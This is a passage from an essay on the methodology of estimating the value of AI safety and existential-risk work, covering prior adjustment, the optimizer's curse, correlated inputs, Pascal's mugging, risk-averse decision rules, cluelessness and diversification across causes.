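David Barry made a similar point in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it was among the most favourable 5%. The prior for a charity of that kind is then about $4,500 per life if the cost-effectiveness of most charities spans four powers of ten, and $260 if it spans only one. In another comment, Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates but objected to using a bell curve over powers of ten, because some programmes do harm and such a curve cannot include values below zero.

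The adjustment doesn't show by itself that reducing existential risk is a poor use of money. In Karnofsky's first examples, the estimate is ten standard deviations above the prior's mean, where the prior's density is about 5 × 10²¹ times lower than at the mean. Someone with that prior has practically ruled out such a large effect before seeing any evidence. Readers who apply the adjustment can also count the same doubt twice, if the person who made the estimate had already lowered it because it looked too good to be true.

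More evidence helps if it is independent. Four independent estimates of 49, each as rough as Jurkovic's, would raise the median from 0.35 to 2.2 and the mean from 2.9 to 8.3. The published career estimates are not independent. For example, the per-doubling estimate of 1.8 microdooms and Hazem's calculator both take their 5% from the same commenter's guess.

Choosing the best of many rough estimates makes the problem worse. Suppose ten careers would each avert exactly one microdoom, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of one power of ten. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be around 30 microdooms. This is called the optimizer's curse, and *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) connects it with Karnofsky's argument. In a follow-up, GiveWell suggested requiring a minimum estimated cost-effectiveness and, among the options that pass, weighing the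 strength of the evidence more heavily than the size of the estimate.

### Inputs that move together

Multiplying the average of one input by the average of another gives the right answer only if the two are uncorrelated. Risk and the number of future lives are usually correlated, so Thorstad wants models to estimate them together.

A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a project would remove 1% of this century's risk and two kinds of world are equally likely:

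| | Risk this century | Microdooms averted | Lives expected after surviving this century | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world | 20% | 2,000 | 10¹¹ | 200 million |
| Safe world | 0.2% | 20 | 10¹⁴ | 2 billion |
| Average | 10.1% | 1,010 | 5 × 10¹³ | 1.1 billion |

Multiplying the average number of microdooms by the average number of lives gives about 50 billion lives saved, 46 times the correct figure of 1.1 billion. The result is too high because it combines the large risk reduction from the dangerous world with the huge population from the safe one.

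The inputs for a career can be correlated too. Someone may think an AI catastrophe is likely because alignment is very hard, in which case doubling the field would probably remove only a small share of the risk. Suppose it is equally likely that the risk is 50% and a doubling removes 1% of it, or that the risk is 2% and a doubling removes 20% of it. A doubling then averts 0.45 percentage points on average. Multiplying the average risk (26%) by the average share removed (10.5%) gives 2.7 points, which is about six times too high.

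Correlations between inputs can also make an estimate too low. If dangerous AI arrives soon, the risk may be higher and the field will have done less work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 10% and the field does 15,000 researcher-years of work in total, and a 50% chance that the risk is 2% and the field does 150,000. If each doubling of total work removes 5% of the risk, a year of average work averts 0.25 microdooms in expectation. Calculating from the average risk and the average amount of work gives 0.05.

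Because the inputs here vary by factors of ten or more, averaging each one separately can distort the estimate. The remedy is to calculate the result within each scenario and then average the results, as with different levels of future risk. Separate averages are easier to publish and check, and they introduce little error when the inputs vary only slightly.

### Small chances of enormous payoffs

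In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. However implausible the threat, he can name a number so large that paying has the higher expected value. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always ranks a tiny chance of a large enough benefit above a guaranteed moderate one. Tarsney's pessimistic calculation comes close to fanaticism, since almost all of its expected value comes from a chance of 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

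*Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) responds to Matthews, a critic of this kind of argument, who doubted that anyone understands the risks well enough to tell whether a charity lowers the chance of doom by 10⁻¹⁷ or by a vastly smaller amount. The post agrees that arguments that depend on such distinctions are shaky, but replies that people concerned about AI risk rarely use such arguments and don't depend on them.

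The chance of success needn't be tiny for the field as a whole. In the earlier example of doubling a field of 2,000, the newcomers together have a one-in-400 chance of preventing a catastrophe, or one in 800,000 each. If they all ignored a chance that small, they would give up the one-in-400 chance.

This reply works for the chance of preventing a catastrophe, but not for the chance that the future will be enormous. A one-in-800,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1.25 microdooms, which saves 10,000 present lives in expectation. But if someone's case also depends on a one-in-a-million credence in a galaxy-wide civilisation, their chance of producing the benefit they are counting on is only one in 800 billion.

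Some critics add that we shouldn't guess an outcome's size and probability separately, because the probability may fall as fast as the size grows. Suppose the chance that the future holds more than *N* lives is proportional to *N*⁻ᵅ. If α is 1, every tenfold increase in size makes an outcome ten times less likely, so each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the expected total. If α is 1.5, each range adds about a third as much as the one before, so the largest futures hardly matter. If α is 0.5, each range adds about three times as much, so the largest futures dominate.

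The objection therefore succeeds only if α is above 1, and nobody has the data to estimate α. The possible population sizes may also not follow a smooth curve, since the population would jump if people could settle other stars. But the critics are right to demand a justification for each probability. The Milky Way scenario in Newberry's table has 10²² times as many lives as the Earth scenario, so anyone who leaves it out must give it a credence well below 10⁻²², and anyone who relies on it must defend a credence above that.

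People can also reject the rule of maximising expected value. Rethink Priorities applied several risk-averse rules to Duffy's hypothetical projects. The table gives the results as powers of ten, so 2 means 100 units of value per $1,000 and −2 means a loss of 100.

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Risk-neutral | Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Averse to raising the probability of catastrophe | Averse to the worst outcomes |
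|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns, higher value for hens | | | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Scenario 9 | 20% | 55% | 2.9 | −2.7 | −2.6 | 2.1 |
| Scenario 5 | 90% | 55% | 2.3 | −1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Malaria nets | | | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Scenarios 7 and 9 are equally good for a risk-neutral donor. Duffy used two models of a donor who is averse to making no difference or doing harm. In one, even a slight aversion makes Scenario 9 worse than doing nothing, while Scenario 7 remains worthwhile. In the other, even Scenario 7 has a negative score (−1.2). The score for malaria nets hardly changes under any rule for handling risk, because a large nets programme is almost certain to save somebody.

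In Duffy's table, aversion to the worst outcomes takes existential risk work in Scenario 5 from ten times as good as malaria nets to only about 25% better. Yet she writes that this aversion makes such work more cost-effective relative to the alternatives.

Aversion to making no difference is also questionable in a donor, because it concerns the donor's own contribution more than what happens to the world. If a thousand donors each refused to fund work with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a disaster, they could all save a few people with bed nets and leave the disaster far more likely. Risk aversion has more effect when the expected advantage is modest, so it fits well with Thorstad's strategy of shedding zeroes, in which each correction to the arithmetic makes that advantage smaller.

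### Effects nobody can foresee

Cluelessness is the problem that an action's long-run consequences may be impossible to predict, even in expectation. For example, a driver who kills a pedestrian might have killed the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent, and that government might have been good or bad. Reducing existential risk looked like a way around the problem, because people can identify some dangers today and survival seems good whatever happens afterwards.

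Thorstad doubts that it is. If researchers overlooked background risk and the other factors he corrected for, they have probably overlooked more. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* raises the same worry as Friedman and colleagues, that humanity could spread suffering through space if it survives.

One commenter on the post replies with a reversal test. The commenter argues that the stakes are so large in both directions that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if doing nothing were best, so anyone who rejects reducing the risk should explain why they don't try to increase it. The test shows that the expected value of reducing the risk is unlikely to be exactly zero, but not whether it is positive or negative. A person who can't tell which it is has no reason to reduce the risk or to increase it.

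Another commenter gives a better answer by relying on the benefits to the next few generations, as Duffy does, because a wide range of moral views would count them as good. But this gives up the astronomical numbers, so safety work then has to compete with global health and animal welfare on its near-term benefits.

### Safer ways to use the numbers

A useful estimate gives a range as well as a single number. Readers of Jurkovic's estimate, as adjusted above, need the median (0.35 microdooms), the mean (2.9 microdooms) and a separate probability that the work does harm. If the work has an 80% chance of helping and a 20% chance of doing equal harm, the mean falls to about 1.7 microdooms.

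Sensitivity tests show which inputs matter. The simplest test changes one input at a time to find the value at which the decision changes. Doubling the width of the prior raised the mean about 150-fold, so correcting a small error in the field's headcount matters little by comparison. Correlated inputs have to be changed together, or the test will combine the risk of a dangerous world with the population of a safe one.

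Other people should also be able to reproduce the result. Hazem's post omitted the intermediate steps, which made its errors harder to trace. Duffy published a spreadsheet and the code for her model. When the figures for the burden of malaria changed in 2023, she reran it and reported no appreciable difference in the results.

Finally, *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* recommends dividing resources among several causes and moral outlooks. It quotes an example from Karnofsky with ten worldviews, one of which looks five times as good as each of the others. Because returns diminish, putting all the money into that one can do less good than spreading it across all ten. With logarithmic returns, for instance, the best split gives 36% to that worldview and about 7% to each of the others.

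The post describes three ways to do this with a career. A person can work on research or community-building that supports many causes, earn money and donate it to several, or specialise in one cause while others cover the rest. Donations are easy to redirect when the evidence changes, but specialists build up skills and a reputation that make it hard to leave their cause, even after they lose confidence in the work.

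A commenter objected that this reasoning suits large funders better than individuals. A foundation can spend enough on one cause to use up its best opportunities, but one more researcher in a field of 2,000 barely changes what the next one can achieve. The commenter concluded that someone who wants to maximise expected value should pick the best option and stick to it, leaving diversification to the community. The author answered that moral uncertainty and cluelessness make it impossible to calculate which option is best.

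Another commenter pointed out that this answer undermines the recommendation, because someone who thinks safety work is slightly more likely to help than to harm can reasonably give it a small share of their effort, but someone who has no idea whether it helps has no reason to give it any. The author accepted the distinction, said they had no idea whether AI safety work helps, and concluded that it should get no weight in their portfolio.
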